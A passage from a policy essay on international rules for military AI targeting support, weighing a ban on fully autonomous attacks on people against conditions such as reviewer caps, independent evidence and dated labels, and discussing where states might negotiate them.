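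However, a condition can be as absolute as a ban. The rule "Never attack a person without evidence independent of the software" allows no exception for urgency or military advantage, so it is a red line in the strict sense. It forbids attacks based on poor evidence, whichever step of the chain produced that evidence. Outsiders would have great trouble detecting a breach, but the rule is no weaker than a ban on a kind of weapon.

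### A ban at one step and conditions at the others

Conditions without a ban on full autonomy give an army a reason to remove the reviewer. If each reviewer may approve only 36 targets a day, an obvious way to avoid the cap is to use a drone that needs no approval. A ban would rule this out. But a ban without conditions encourages armies to produce long lists of targets and have a hurried officer approve them, which the conditions are meant to prevent.

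For autonomous weapons, the joint appeal by Guterres and the ICRC's president in 2023 already combined a ban with limits on use, as Shany notes. A scheme for the whole chain could extend this pattern to earlier steps:

| Step | Rule |
|---|---|
| Approval and engagement | Ban: no weapon may attack a person whom nobody has chosen. Autonomous attacks on objects stay within limits of area and time |
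| Nomination and prioritisation | A cap for each reviewer, and independent evidence for every person on the list |
| Analysis | Tests before use, a date and source for every label, and records that investigators can follow |

These conditions might have helped at Minab, where none of the bans would have reliably prevented the strike. A date beside the building's label would have shown reviewers that the label was years old. If the rules had also required a recent second source for old labels, someone would have had to look at a new satellite image and might have noticed the playground.

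The ban could instead apply earlier in the chain, leaving fewer cases for the conditions to cover. If it forbade software to nominate people, the 100 men would not be on the hypothetical cell's list, and 25 reviewers could handle the rest. If the ban applied only at engagement, the men would stay on the list and the cell would need 125 staff to handle their cases properly. An army that could not find the extra 100 staff would be under constant pressure to relax the rule on evidence.

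States would also have to decide where to negotiate the two parts. One of three options Blanchard and Bruun set out is to add decision support to the existing talks on autonomous weapons, where states have spent a decade discussing how people and machines share targeting work. But states have mostly avoided singling out AI in those talks, so they might miss problems such as how armies collect data. Decision support also covers so many tasks that the discussion could become superficial. The Geneva group that holds the talks works by consensus, so adding target lists would probably give some governments another reason to block an agreement.

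A separate process could take on these wider questions, perhaps in the UN's First Committee or at the international summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain. But participants would need time to agree on its scope, and its rules might contradict those for autonomous weapons. A Patriot battery could fall under one set of rules in manual mode and another in auto-fire.

Under the third option, states would agree on general rules for military AI without mentioning decision support. This option is the most flexible, but such rules are unlikely to limit how many files a reviewer may approve. Blanchard and Bruun think the evidence could justify any of the three options, and recommend that states consider whether they need a dedicated process. Human Rights Watch already divides the subject in a similar way. Its briefing covers decision support and leaves autonomous weapons to a separate treaty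 with its own prohibitions.

Some hard cases would remain even if states agreed on a combination. Troops under artillery fire cannot spend ten minutes on each enemy gun, and armies could easily stretch an exception for self-defence to cover a planned campaign. The ban in the table would also leave truck drivers unprotected.

The combination also does not settle how many mistakes are too many. Suppose one file in twenty is wrong. A reviewer who reads 36 files a day and catches 80 per cent of the errors approves about one wrong target every three days. If she reads 60 a day and catches only 70 per cent, she approves nearly one every day. Tests can measure that difference, but governments would have to decide how many more wrong attacks they will accept for the extra speed. Few would want to write that number into a treaty.
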